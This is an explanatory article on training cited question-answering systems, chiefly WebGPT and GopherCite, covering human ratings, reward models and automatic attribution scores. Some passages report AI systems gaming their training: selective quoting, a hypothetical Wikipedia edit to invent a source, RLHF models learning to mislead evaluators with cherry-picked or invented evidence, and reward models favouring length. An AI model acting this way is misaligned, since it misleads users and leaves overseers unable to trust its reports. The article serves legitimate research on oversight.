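# From human ratings to automatic attribution rewards in cited question answering

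## What is cited question answering, and how are models trained to do it?

In cited question answering, a system answers a question in ordinary language and cites a supporting text for each claim. A reader who doubts a claim can check the cited passage instead of searching from scratch. Researchers use *attribution* to mean linking a claim to an identified source that supports it. To produce a cited answer, a search step first fetches documents from the web or a fixed collection. A language model, a neural network that produces text one token (a word or word fragment) at a time, then uses them to write the answer with its citations.

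*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from GopherCite, a system built by the AI company DeepMind. When asked where the ancestors of the domestic goat originated, GopherCite answers western Asia. Below the answer, it shows a quotation from a web page called "The History and Domestication of Goats" that includes the words "adapted from the wild bezoar ibex (Capra aegagrus) in western Asia". Other systems put a bracketed number after each sentence and list the numbered passages underneath. Some show only a web address, so the reader has to find the relevant lines.

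### Four properties of a cited answer

The goat answer seems fine, but it could have gone wrong in four separate ways. The answer might be false, the quotation might not support it, the web page might be unreliable, or the model might have produced the answer without using the page.

A source supports a claim if the cited text is enough to establish it. Support is separate from truth. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) imagine a model that correctly names Berlin as the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's night-life, which doesn't support the answer. False answers can also be judged as supported. When Menick and colleagues asked GopherCite what drinking Red Bull gives you, it answered "wings" and quoted a page containing the drink's advertising slogan, and raters accepted the answer as supported.

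Reliability is a property of the source. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that answer the same medical question, one citing a government health agency and the other a personal wellness blog. Both answers may reproduce their sources accurately and may even look identical. The paper also treats reliability as relative to the question, since a personal blog is good enough for everyday cooking but not for medicine. An answer that quotes an unreliable source accurately can still be false. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a question-answering system that the AI company OpenAI built around a text-based web browser. Asked about wishing for something in a dream, the system drew on an unreliable source and answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. Bad sources are also hard to notice from the answer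 alone. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (2026), web search answers that relied on untrustworthy sources did no worse than the others on fluency, topicality or scope.

The fourth property, whether the model used the source, is the hardest to see. Any large language model almost certainly has stored in its weights that Berlin is the capital of Germany. It can write the answer from memory and then attach whichever retrieved document matches, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. If that document states the answer, the output is identical to that of a model that relied on it. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

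Testing for a causal effect means changing the input and observing the output. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, did this with a question about who plays the Joker in the Batman film *The Dark Knight*. Their model answered Heath Ledger and cited an article about him. They then added four words of that answer to the end of an unrelated plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still available, so a little shared wording was enough to change the citation. The experiment does not show where the model got Ledger's name.

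A person can judge support from the claim and the quoted passage alone. Judging truth takes knowledge of the world, judging reliability takes knowledge of who published the page, and judging use takes experiments on the model. This largely explains why support became the property researchers tried hardest to measure.

### Why matching against a reference text failed

Researchers need a score to train or compare systems. For short answers, a program can compute one automatically by checking whether the reply contains the stored answer, such as "Heath Ledger". Early work on paragraph-length answers extended this idea with ROUGE, a family of metrics that measure how much wording a generated text shares with a human-written reference. The variant ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. Researchers usually tested on ELI5, a dataset of questions and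 answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021), in *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, built a system that topped the public ELI5 leaderboard, then showed that the leaderboard's scores were a poor measure of answer quality. They repeated each validation question five times and submitted the result as the answer. This scored 20.0, higher than two published systems that retrieved documents and wrote real answers (16.1 and 18.5). Their own system scored 24.4, while the longest human answer to each question scored 21.2 against the other human answers. Yet volunteers who compared the system's answers with those human answers preferred the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time.

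The trouble is that a long-form question has many good answers. Dozens of good explanations for "What causes traffic?" could use different analogies and share few phrases, but nearly all of them would contain the question's nouns. Copying the question therefore earns credit, and so does writing a longer answer.

In another experiment, Krishna and colleagues replaced the retrieved documents with random paragraphs from Wikipedia. The ROUGE-L score only fell from 24.42 to 24.20, and volunteers could barely tell the two sets of answers apart. The system had not been using its sources, and ROUGE-L could not detect this because it compares an answer only with reference answers. The dataset was partly to blame, since at least 81% of the validation questions had a paraphrase in the training data, so a model could do well from memory.

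They concluded that human evaluation is necessary, although they found it difficult. Their annotators often did not know the technical subjects and took about two minutes to compare each pair of answers. Nakano and colleagues made human comparisons the main measure of WebGPT and gave the failure of ROUGE-L as their reason. They also changed the task by letting annotators look at the evidence while they judged, as *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) notes.

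### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large amount of text. The first method is learning from demonstrations, also called supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning. People carry out the task, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each step they took. For WebGPT, these steps included search commands, clicks on links and the sentences of the answer.

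Demonstrations teach the format and a basic competence, but training on them has two limits. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), whose recipe WebGPT followed, points out that the training objective treats an invented fact and a poorly chosen synonym alike, as departures from the human text. Imitation is also unlikely to take a model far beyond the people it imitates.

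The next tool is the comparison, in which a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Researchers use thousands of these choices to train a *reward model*, usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for a question and answer. The number should predict which answers people will prefer.

The link between choices and numbers comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of contests. It assigns each answer a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that A beats B at $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. If one writes each strength as $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, and divides top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$, the result is

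$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}} = \text{sigmoid}(r_A - r_B)$$

The sigmoid function converts the difference between two answers' scores into a number between 0 and 1, which is the reward model's predicted probability that raters will choose A over B. Equal scores give 50%, a one-point lead for A gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. During training, each comparison contributes a loss of $-\log \text{sigmoid}(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. The loss is 0.31 when the answer the rater chose leads by one point and 1.31 when it trails by one, and training adjusts the reward model to reduce the total.

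As Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, only the differences between a reward model's scores matter. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. A rater may choose a cited answer because its source is sound, because it is clearly written or because it sounds confident, but the data contain only the choice, not the reason. Whether the reward model tracks truth, support or style therefore depends on what the raters paid attention to.

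### Best-of-n and the drift penalty

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n*. The language model generates n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the system shows the user the top one. If four answers score 0.2, 1.1, −0.5 and 0.7, the user sees the second. This method doesn't change the language model, so it can only pick from answers the model already produces, and it requires generating n times as many answers for every question. Nakano and colleagues call this procedure rejection sampling, and Menick and colleagues call it reranking. Lambert uses "rejection sampling" only for a variant that then fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring answers.

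In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Over many rounds, the model can change so much that its answers no longer resemble the limited set the reward model learned from. The reward model may then give high scores to answers that aren't good. Continuing to raise the score after real quality has stopped improving is called *overoptimisation*.

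The usual safeguard is a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Stiennon and colleagues write the full reward for an output $y$ to an input $x$ as

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the output, and $\pi_0(y|x)$ is the probability that the starting model gave it. If training has left the probability unchanged, the ratio is 1, its logarithm is 0 and there is no penalty. If training has made the output ten times as probable, the penalty is about 2.3β, and $r$ must be higher by at least that much to offset it. The average of the logarithm over the model's own outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is why the penalty is commonly called the "KL penalty".

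According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. The smaller the constant β, the further the model can move from its starting point to raise its score. WebGPT and GopherCite both used such a penalty.

### Scores without raters

Best-of-n and reinforcement learning can use scores from any procedure that returns a number, not only scores from people. Two kinds of automatic scorer recur in work on citations.

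*Natural language inference* (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one text entails another. An NLI model can be used to estimate whether a cited passage supports a claim by predicting whether the passage entails it. An *LLM judge* is a general language model prompted to grade an answer or a citation, using written instructions much like those a human rater would receive. An *attribution reward* is a training reward computed from an automatic judgment of whether citations support claims. A *verifiable reward* is instead computed by comparing the final answer with a stored correct one, and need not depend on the citations.

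### Chronology, 2021 to 2026

- December 2021: OpenAI publishes WebGPT, which gathers passages while browsing and learns from human comparisons of answers shown with their references.
- March 2022: DeepMind publishes GopherCite, which backs each answer with a verbatim quotation and also learns from human raters.
- Later in 2022: researchers at Google introduce AutoAIS, which uses an NLI model to estimate a human judgment of support.
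- 2023: the benchmark ALCE asks models to cite retrieved passages sentence by sentence.
- 2024: research groups begin to train models on attribution rewards. In December Wallat and colleagues separate the question of support from the question of use.
- 2025: the search agents Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search learn to issue their own queries through reinforcement learning. As Khan and Bhuyan note, their reward depends on the final answer and never on whether the model used the passage it cites.
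- 2026: Seo and colleagues score citations from ten commercial models on the suitability of the source as well as on fidelity to it, and Khan and Bhuyan propose adding attribution to the reward of search agents.

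## What did WebGPT's raters reward?

OpenAI told WebGPT's raters to put the most weight on whether an answer contained unsupported information. But training used only their overall preference between two answers, so support influenced training only through its effect on that preference.

### From a question to a cited answer

Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to operate a text-only web browser. They trained versions with 760 million, 13 billion and 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. At each step the model receives a written summary of the question, its past actions and the text at its current position on the page. This summary is its only memory of earlier steps. The model then outputs one command, such as a query for the Bing search engine, a link to follow, a phrase to find or an instruction to scroll.

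One of the commands, "Quote", lets the model save a passage from the page. The model writes out the passage, or just its opening and closing words, and the browser checks that the page contains it. If it does, the browser stores the passage as a reference, along with the page's title and domain name. This check stops the model from inventing a quotation, although the model can still pick a misleading one.

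The model browses until it issues a command to stop or reaches a limit on the number of actions or the total length of its references. If it has stored at least one extract, it then receives the question and the extracts, without the rest of the pages, and writes an answer that cites the extracts with bracketed numbers.

To answer a randomly chosen question about why certain words count as "bad", the largest model stored five extracts from three web pages. Its answer cited two of them, both from one Vermont radio station page, and stayed close to their wording. The page explains that bad words tend to concern parts of life people dislike discussing in public, "like bathroom functions". The answer makes the same point with the same example, so a rater can check it by reading one paragraph.

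### Demonstrations, comparisons and training

Nakano and colleagues collected 6,209 demonstrations, in which people answered questions using a graphical version of the same browser, and 21,548 comparisons between pairs of answers, each shown with its own references. ELI5 supplied 92% of the demonstration questions and 98% of the comparison questions. The data came from 56 contractors, most of whom had at least an undergraduate degree. The five most active supplied about half of it, so a few people had a large influence on what the model learned.

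The demonstrations taught GPT-3 to use the browser. Nakano and colleagues then trained a reward model on about 16,000 of the comparisons, keeping the other 5,500 for evaluation. They treated a tie as a 50% chance of each answer winning. Doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8%, while doubling its parameter count raised it by only about 0.4%.

The WebGPT researchers used the reward model for both best-of-n (with n of 4, 16 or 64) and reinforcement learning. In both cases, each episode of browsing and answering received a single score, which had to reward both good searching and good writing. During reinforcement learning, the researchers also had the model write 15 more answers from the same references after each episode, which roughly halved the data it needed.

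### How raters compared two answers

The rating procedure was much more detailed than a simple choice between two texts. It had seven steps:

1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense or should not be answered. Raters skipped the rest of the comparison for a flagged question.
2. Read the first answer and its references.
3. Rate the trustworthiness of each reference the answer relies on.
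4. Label every claim in the answer with its level of support and its relevance to the question.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the second answer.
6. Compare the answers on unsupported and irrelevant information, on the usefulness of the information at each level of support, and on coherence.
7. Weigh everything up and decide which answer is more useful overall.

For each comparison, raters chose from a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". For most of the project, they had to complete every step in only 10% of comparisons, and just the final rating was compulsory in the rest.

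Nakano and colleagues asked raters to judge whether a claim was "supported", meaning that a reliable reference backed it or that it was common knowledge. They did not ask raters to research whether the claim was true, because they thought this would be difficult and subjective. Their definition of support is looser than the strict one, in which the cited text alone must establish the claim. It combines support with the reliability of the source and allows some claims to have no citation.

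Both parts of the definition left room for disagreement. When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it listed difficult judgment calls, including what makes a source reliable and which claims are too obvious to need support. In *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, Dunn (2024) worked through the procedure himself and found many cases that were ambiguous or led to a misleading final rating. He dropped the common-knowledge category from his own procedures because people differ widely in what they consider common knowledge and their beliefs are often inaccurate.

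For the final rating, the instructions encouraged raters to use their judgment but to consider these criteria in roughly descending order of priority:

1. whether the answer contains unsupported information;
2. whether it answers the core question;
3. whether it adds other helpful information;
4. whether it is coherent and free of citation errors;
5. how much irrelevant information it contains, which could matter more in extreme cases.

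Under this ordering, a less detailed answer with a source for every claim should usually rank above a fuller answer with an unsupported claim. Between two fully supported answers that address the question, the one with more useful detail should rank higher.

### What reached the reward model

Nakano and colleagues trained the reward model only on the final preference. They merged "much better" with "better", so each comparison was labeled a win, a loss or a tie. An answer that lost because of an unsupported claim received the same label as one that lost because it rambled.

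The researchers added an auxiliary loss that trained the reward model to also predict some of the raters' other judgments, hoping this would help it predict the final preference. It did not significantly improve accuracy on comparisons held back from training. The experiment tested only whether these judgments help predict an overall preference, not whether a separate reward for support would have produced better-supported answers. Raters could also skip these judgments most of the time, so there may have been too few to learn from.

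OpenAI did not think WebGPT had picked up much of the nuance in its criteria. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that a reward model trained on the raters' choices may learn to favour longer answers instead. The researchers trained one on the roughly 19,600 comparisons that OpenAI released, starting from the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-7B. It predicted the preferred answer 61.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is less poor than it sounds, since WebGPT's raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. But the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with answer length, where 1 would be a perfect match.

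The preference for length carried over into training. When Singhal and colleagues used this reward model for reinforcement learning, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the improvement in reward remained. They also trained a reward model on comparisons balanced so that the longer answer was no more likely to win than the shorter one. Its accuracy was 52.6%, close to chance.

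Singhal and colleagues' experiments show that a reward model can easily learn length from these data instead of the criteria raters were asked to apply. They do not show that WebGPT's raters simply liked long answers, since a longer answer can contain more supported and useful information, which the instructions told raters to value. OpenAI's largest reward model also had 25 times as many parameters as theirs and may have learned more from the same choices.

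### How good were the answers?

Nakano and colleagues' best system was the 175-billion-parameter model trained on demonstrations, with the reward model choosing the best of 64 answers. They first compared its answers with those of the people who had provided the demonstrations, using ELI5 questions held out from both stages of training. Raters followed the same seven-step procedure and preferred WebGPT's answer 56% of the time, with ties counted as half. The researchers concluded that human feedback was essential, because imitation alone would not normally pass 50%. They allowed that it might if it made the model more consistent than the people it copied.

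This test used essentially the same criteria as the reward. WebGPT met them slightly better than the demonstrators did, but the test doesn't show whether people outside the project would share those criteria.

A second test partly checked that by comparing WebGPT's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, which rarely have citations. The researchers removed WebGPT's citations and references and hired new raters who had never seen the detailed instructions. These raters got short instructions to judge which answer was more accurate, easier to follow and more helpful, and to check unfamiliar claims with a search engine. They preferred WebGPT's answers 69% of the time. Krishna and colleagues' earlier system reached only 23% against Reddit answers, though it used far less computing power.

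Nakano and colleagues nevertheless considered the comparison with demonstrators more meaningful than the one with ELI5 answers. Without references, raters struggle to check facts, and with such brief instructions it is hard to know what they are rewarding. WebGPT's answers differed in style from those on ELI5, so raters might have guessed which was which. People who post on ELI5 also often want an original, simple explanation, which WebGPT was not meant to provide.

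Further comparisons measured what the reward model added to training on demonstrations. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to those of the same model trained on demonstrations alone 68% of the time, compared with 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods gave little benefit over best-of-64 alone, and the final system left reinforcement learning out. Best-of-64 likely did better partly because it can visit many more websites and judge the results with hindsight, and partly because reinforcement learning is more prone to overoptimising the reward model, which was trained mainly on answers from best-of-64 and from models trained on demonstrations alone.

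None of these tests measured how often WebGPT's answers were false. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT invented fewer facts than GPT-3 on ELI5 questions, but they did not test this directly because raters found subtle fabrications hard to spot. Most of the errors they saw were mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources.

The WebGPT paper measured truth on TruthfulQA, a set of short questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. WebGPT's answers were true 75% of the time, and both true and informative 54% of the time. The second figure matters because "I have no comment" counts as true, and GPT-3 gave that reply to 49% of the questions when prompted to be helpful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 with a different prompt said you would have seven years of bad luck, while WebGPT said you might cut yourself and annoy people. WebGPT beat GPT-3 on both measures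 but did worse than humans. The comparison with GPT-3 was slightly uneven because people graded WebGPT's answers and an automatic metric graded GPT-3's.

Nakano and colleagues credited the improvement to better sources, which both Bing's filtering and the rating instructions encouraged. But the model still sometimes quoted highly unreliable pages, perhaps because TruthfulQA's questions differ so much from those on ELI5. They also worried that citations would make WebGPT's answers look more authoritative and lead users to trust them too much.

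### Why use references at all?

Nakano and colleagues required WebGPT to give references mainly to make rating easier. Raters need less outside knowledge to judge whether references support an answer than to judge whether the answer is true, so they should make fewer mistakes.

It is also easier to write clear rules for judging support. Raters who follow the same rules are more likely to agree, so the reward model can learn more from each comparison. Researchers can also inspect the whole browsing process to see how WebGPT put an answer together.

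The first two benefits come from asking raters whether the references support a claim instead of whether the claim is true. This works well when the references fairly represent the evidence, but WebGPT selects its own references, and its reward depends on how raters respond to them.

### The cherry-picking problem

Nakano and colleagues raised this objection themselves. Suppose ten sources discuss a claim, and the two that favour it are wrong but well written. A model that quotes those two can receive a high rating, because the rater sees apparently reliable support and isn't told to look for the other eight. Training then makes such selective quoting more likely. The researchers expected the problem to grow as models became more capable and questions became harder or more subjective.

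They also described a more extreme version, in which a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking reference for its answer. Reinforcement learning would probably reward this if the model happened to try it. WebGPT could not do this because its browser allowed only search queries and clicks on existing links.

Nakano and colleagues pointed to WebGPT's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question as an early sign of cherry-picking. They tested how much a question's wording matters in a small experiment on well-known conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They wrote 60 questions, with a sceptical, a neutral and an affirming one for each topic. The questions about the moon landing were "Could the moon landing really be fake?", "When did the moon landing happen?" and "Why did the government fake the moon landing?" They put the questions to all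 three sizes of WebGPT and marked an answer as inaccurate if they could not easily verify more than about a quarter of its main claims.

Questions that affirmed a false belief tended to produce inaccurate answers more often, but the researchers found no clear evidence that a question's wording affected whether the answer endorsed the belief. All three models rejected these beliefs more often than they endorsed them, and the larger models rejected them more often. The result for larger models seems to conflict with the prediction that more capable models would make the problem worse.

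Nakano and colleagues called the evidence suggestive and the sample too small for firm conclusions. The experiment also cannot show that the ratings were the cause, because it did not include a model trained only on demonstrations, and a loaded question could lead any model to type a loaded search query.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), tested the underlying worry more directly on a different system. Their model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. Human evaluators then had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage available. The researchers trained the model against two reward models, one built from human judgments of such arguments and the other from general preferences between chatbot replies.

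After training, evaluators accepted 6.0 percentage points more of the model's answers with the first reward model and 9.4 more with the second, but the answers were barely more accurate. Wen and colleagues found that, on questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. The trained model had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and with arguments that were consistent but untrue.

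WebGPT's browser would have blocked the invented quotations, and its raters typically spent about ten minutes on a comparison, but neither safeguard prevents selective quotation. WebGPT's raters also had one disadvantage compared with the evaluators in this study, who had the full passage and could look for evidence the model had left out.

### Debate as a remedy

Nakano and colleagues proposed reducing cherry-picking through *debate*, a training method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei described in 2018. In its usual form, one model answers a question and a second model attacks the weakest step in its argument. The first model defends that step, the second attacks the defence, and so on until the remaining disagreement is simple enough for a person to settle. For cited answers, the models would search for evidence both for and against a claim. In the example of the ten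 sources, the second model would be rewarded for finding some of the other eight.

Hilton (2022), one of WebGPT's lead developers, wrote in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that optimising for human judgments would probably make language models much more truthful, but that WebGPT already showed signs of this approach breaking down. He thought that combining WebGPT's methods with some form of debate, which WebGPT did not include, and with training on deliberately difficult questions could produce a highly truthful assistant once stronger base models were available.

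A simpler way to help raters is to give them an AI research assistant. *Scalable Oversight*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one that searches for evidence on a model's claims and writes a report for the rater. The researchers measure its value by comparing raters' accuracy with and without the report.

Both remedies still leave the final decision to a person, and Dunn's tests show how a person can misjudge even a simple claim. He wrote increasingly strict checking procedures and looked for false claims that would pass them. The strictest required several reputable sources, plus another that the rater had found independently. It still passed the statement "Scientists have conclusively shown the existence of precognition" (paranormal knowledge of future events). Dunn found direct or indirect support for the statement in *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, a Canadian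 public broadcaster's news article, a specialist dictionary and two books by academics.

Dunn chose the example to make the procedure fail, and he counted a source as supportive if a rater could reasonably read it that way, so his test does not show how often such failures occur. The test also had no opposing model to present the sceptical evidence. An independent search did not supply that evidence either, because most of the top results for "precognition" came from sources that could be read as supporting it.

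## What did GopherCite's raters reward?

GopherCite's raters rewarded answers that made sense as a reply and came with a quotation that convinced them. WebGPT's raters had weighed unsupported claims against several other factors. DeepMind gave GopherCite's raters a firmer rule, telling them that if only one of two answers was both plausible and supported, they should prefer it.

### A program checks the quotation, a person checks the support

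Menick and colleagues built GopherCite by fine-tuning Gopher, DeepMind's language model with 280 billion parameters. GopherCite writes each response as one string containing a claim, the title of a source document and a quotation from that document. Special punctuation shows where each part begins and ends, so a program can separate them. In a response about the cartoon *Scooby-Doo*, the claim is "A Great Dane dog", the title is "Scooby-Doo", and the quotation is a sentence listing the characters, including "their talking Great Dane named Scooby-Doo".

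GopherCite can choose any token in its vocabulary while writing a claim. Once it opens a title or a quotation, a program keeps the text exact by blocking every token that does not fit the retrieved documents. After "their talking Great", for instance, the model can continue with "Dane", close the quotation or begin a new fragment from the documents, but it cannot insert words of its own. Without this restriction, the fine-tuned model produced perfect quotations about 75% of the time.

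The code for the restriction was only a prototype, so during reinforcement learning the researchers added a penalty that needed no rater. An answer lost 2 points if a part was missing or malformed, the title did not belong to a retrieved document, or the quotation was very short or did not match its source.

An exact quotation may not support the claim, and DeepMind relied on human raters to judge whether it did. For each answer, raters could tick two boxes. An answer was *plausible* if it was "a reasonable reply to the question if you were having a conversation". It was *supported* if the evidence was "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". Raters could not mark an answer as supported if they needed any further information or knew that the answer was false.

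An answer can pass one test and fail the other. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite replied that they are the only fruit that does, and quoted a page with the same statement. Raters marked this as supported but not plausible, presumably because it doesn't explain why. When asked for a town in West Yorkshire on the River Aire with a rugby league team, it answered "Castleford" and quoted a sentence about the town's team. That sentence mentions neither the county nor the river, and raters marked the answer as plausible but not supported.

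When both answers passed or both failed, raters chose freely, though the researchers suggested preferring answers that were more helpful, took less reading or used more natural English. Preferring answers that took less reading should work against the bias towards long answers that Singhal and colleagues found in a reward model trained on WebGPT's comparisons.

GopherCite's raters did not judge whether a source was reliable, which WebGPT's raters had to consider. They saw only the page's title and the quotation, not the web address, and could not look anything up. Their instructions presented the evidence as coming from Wikipedia and told them to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, although GopherCite could quote any page that Google returned. This made their judgment of "supported" closer than WebGPT's to the strict definition of support, but it also meant that nothing in the reward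 discouraged the model from quoting a bad source.

Nor did raters judge whether the model had used the passage it quoted. GopherCite writes the claim first and the quotation second, so the probability of a response to a question $q$, given retrieved documents $c$, is

$$P(\text{claim}, \text{quotation} \mid q, c) = P(\text{claim} \mid q, c) \times P(\text{quotation} \mid \text{claim}, q, c)$$

The second factor means the model chooses a quotation to suit a claim it has already made. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), a podcast interview with one of GopherCite's developers, the host worried that this trains a model to make up convincing-sounding evidence. Irving replied that the model is given the document before it answers, so at least the document is known. He thought that finding out whether the quotation was the real reason for the answer was a task for interpretability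 research, which studies a model's internal workings. Menick and colleagues likewise did not try to guarantee that the evidence reflects why the model gave its answer.

### The training loop

Nakano and colleagues had paid people to demonstrate how to search and write. DeepMind avoided this cost by prompting the original Gopher with a few worked examples and having it generate tens of thousands of cited answers. Raters judged the answers, and the researchers used those rated both plausible and supported for supervised fine-tuning. They fine-tuned for only 60 steps, on 5,151 question-answer pairs, because they wanted the model to learn the format without losing its variety.

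From there the project ran in a loop. The current model produced answers, raters compared them in pairs, and the new data was used to train the next fine-tuned model and the next reward model. Reinforcement learning then trained the model against the reward model, with the usual penalty for drift, and the improved model produced the next batch of answers. The researchers ran the loop four times with short-answer questions, many from Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google Search queries, and twice more with the explanatory questions of ELI5.

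The reward model had 7 billion parameters, one-fortieth the size of the model it scored. It received the question, the claim and the quotation but not the rest of the document, because the researchers wanted it to have the same information as the raters. As a result, neither the ratings nor the model's scores could account for whether the next paragraph of the page contradicted the quotation.

The reward model learned to predict which of two answers raters preferred and, as an auxiliary task, whether raters had judged a single answer to be both supported and plausible. The training loss was the average of the losses on the two tasks. Support therefore influenced the reward model both through the rule raters followed when choosing between answers and through the auxiliary task.

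The WebGPT researchers had tried a similar auxiliary loss and found no significant benefit. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, reused GopherCite's auxiliary task for Sparrow, a later DeepMind system. They added a second task, identifying comparisons in which every answer was poor, and found that the two tasks improved the prediction of preferences. One possible reason for the different results is that DeepMind asked for these labels on every answer, whereas WebGPT's raters could usually skip them.

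To answer a new question, GopherCite sends it to Google Search unchanged. It then writes several candidate answers, each based on one of the top results, and the reward model picks the best. Unlike WebGPT, GopherCite does not write its own queries or follow links, so it depends on Google finding a useful page on the first search.

### Comparisons that no rater made

The reward model's training set contained 33,242 comparisons. The researchers constructed 5,817 of these (17.5%) from FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, rather than collecting them from raters. That was slightly more than the 5,338 comparisons on ELI5 questions.

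FEVER consists of claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia. Other people then labeled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence, and marked the relevant passages. A program can use a template to turn such a claim into a comparison between two answers. For example, the template turns the claim "Roman Atwood is a content creator" into the question "Is it true that Roman Atwood is a content creator?" and supplies the answers "Yes" and "No", both with the same Wikipedia passage. If FEVER lists the claim as supported, the program records "Yes" as the preferred answer and marks it as supported and plausible. If the claim is refuted, the program records "No" as the preferred answer.

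In this template the two answers share a quotation, so the reward model can only predict the winner by determining which answer the quotation supports. A variant instead gives both sides the same answer, but backs one with the real passage and the other with random sentences. Menick and colleagues hoped that such data would make the reward model better at checking whether a quotation supports an answer, and would expose it to questions whose answers cannot be copied from the page.

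The researchers rated 50 of the fabricated comparisons themselves and agreed with the automatic preference 87% of the time. They required at least 85% agreement with their own ratings before admitting a rater to their regular pool. On this small sample, the templates were about as good as an acceptable rater, and far cheaper. People still judged support, because FEVER's annotators had read the evidence and labeled the claims. But those annotators had never seen an answer from GopherCite, and nobody compared the two answers in each pair to produce the preferences. About a sixth of the preference data thus came from FEVER's existing support labels.

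### How often did raters approve?

Menick and colleagues measured the share of answers that raters judged both supported and plausible. Several raters saw each answer, and the majority decided. The table shows the results on filtered subsets of Natural Questions and ELI5, with 90% confidence intervals.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, first answer | 50.4% ± 7.7 | 36.4% ± 7.2 |
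| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% ± 7.5 | 46.3% ± 7.5 |
| Supervised model, best-of-64 | 80.0% ± 6.1 | 57.9% ± 7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning with best-of-n | 74.8% ± 6.7 (n = 64) | 66.9% ± 7.0 (n = 16) |
| Human answer and evidence from the dataset | 83.5% ± 5.7 | none available |

Most of the improvement came from choosing among candidate answers. On Natural Questions, picking the best of 64 answers added about 30 percentage points to the supervised model, while reinforcement learning alone added about 10. As with WebGPT, reinforcement learning brought no further gain on Natural Questions once best-of-64 was in use, though it did help on ELI5. The researchers suspected that reinforcement learning had made the model's answers less varied, which left less to choose from, and noted that its training used four ELI5 questions for every one from Natural Questions.

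On ELI5, when the reward model selected from more candidate answers by the reinforcement-learning model, raters found a smaller share of the selected answers plausible. This may be a mild case of overoptimisation, in which the reward model scored answers that a quotation could support above answers that addressed the question.

Raters also compared GopherCite's answers with human ones. On Natural Questions, they preferred the best system's answer to the dataset's own 49.5% of the time, counting ties as half. On ELI5, they preferred it to the top Reddit answer 42.9% of the time. The ELI5 figure is well below WebGPT's 69%, but the tests differed. DeepMind kept only questions whose top Reddit answer contained a link, which made the human answers better than average, and it showed raters the citations. According to the researchers, these preferences often depended on an answer's structure rather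 than its content.

GopherCite could also decline to answer, replying "I don't know" if the reward model's score for its best candidate fell below a chosen threshold. With the threshold set so that it attempted 70% of the questions, raters approved more than 90% of its answers on Natural Questions and more than 80% on ELI5. The reward model's score was a better guide to which questions to skip than the probability the language model assigned to its own answer.

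A single threshold might not have worked for every question, because each comparison pairs two answers to the same question. The auxiliary task may have helped, since it judges each answer by itself. An operator can adjust the threshold to get fewer but better answers without retraining the model.

Later that year, Google researchers criticized the 80% figure in *Attributed Question Answering* (Bohnet, Tran and colleagues, 2022). They noted that DeepMind had shown raters 307 questions from Natural Questions and let them skip some, then counted only the 115 for which every system had a rated answer. This makes the comparison between systems fair, but they objected that DeepMind's paper hardly explained why raters skipped questions, which makes the 80% hard to interpret. If raters tended to skip confusing questions, the 115 were easier than the full set, and the same system would have scored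 lower on all 307.

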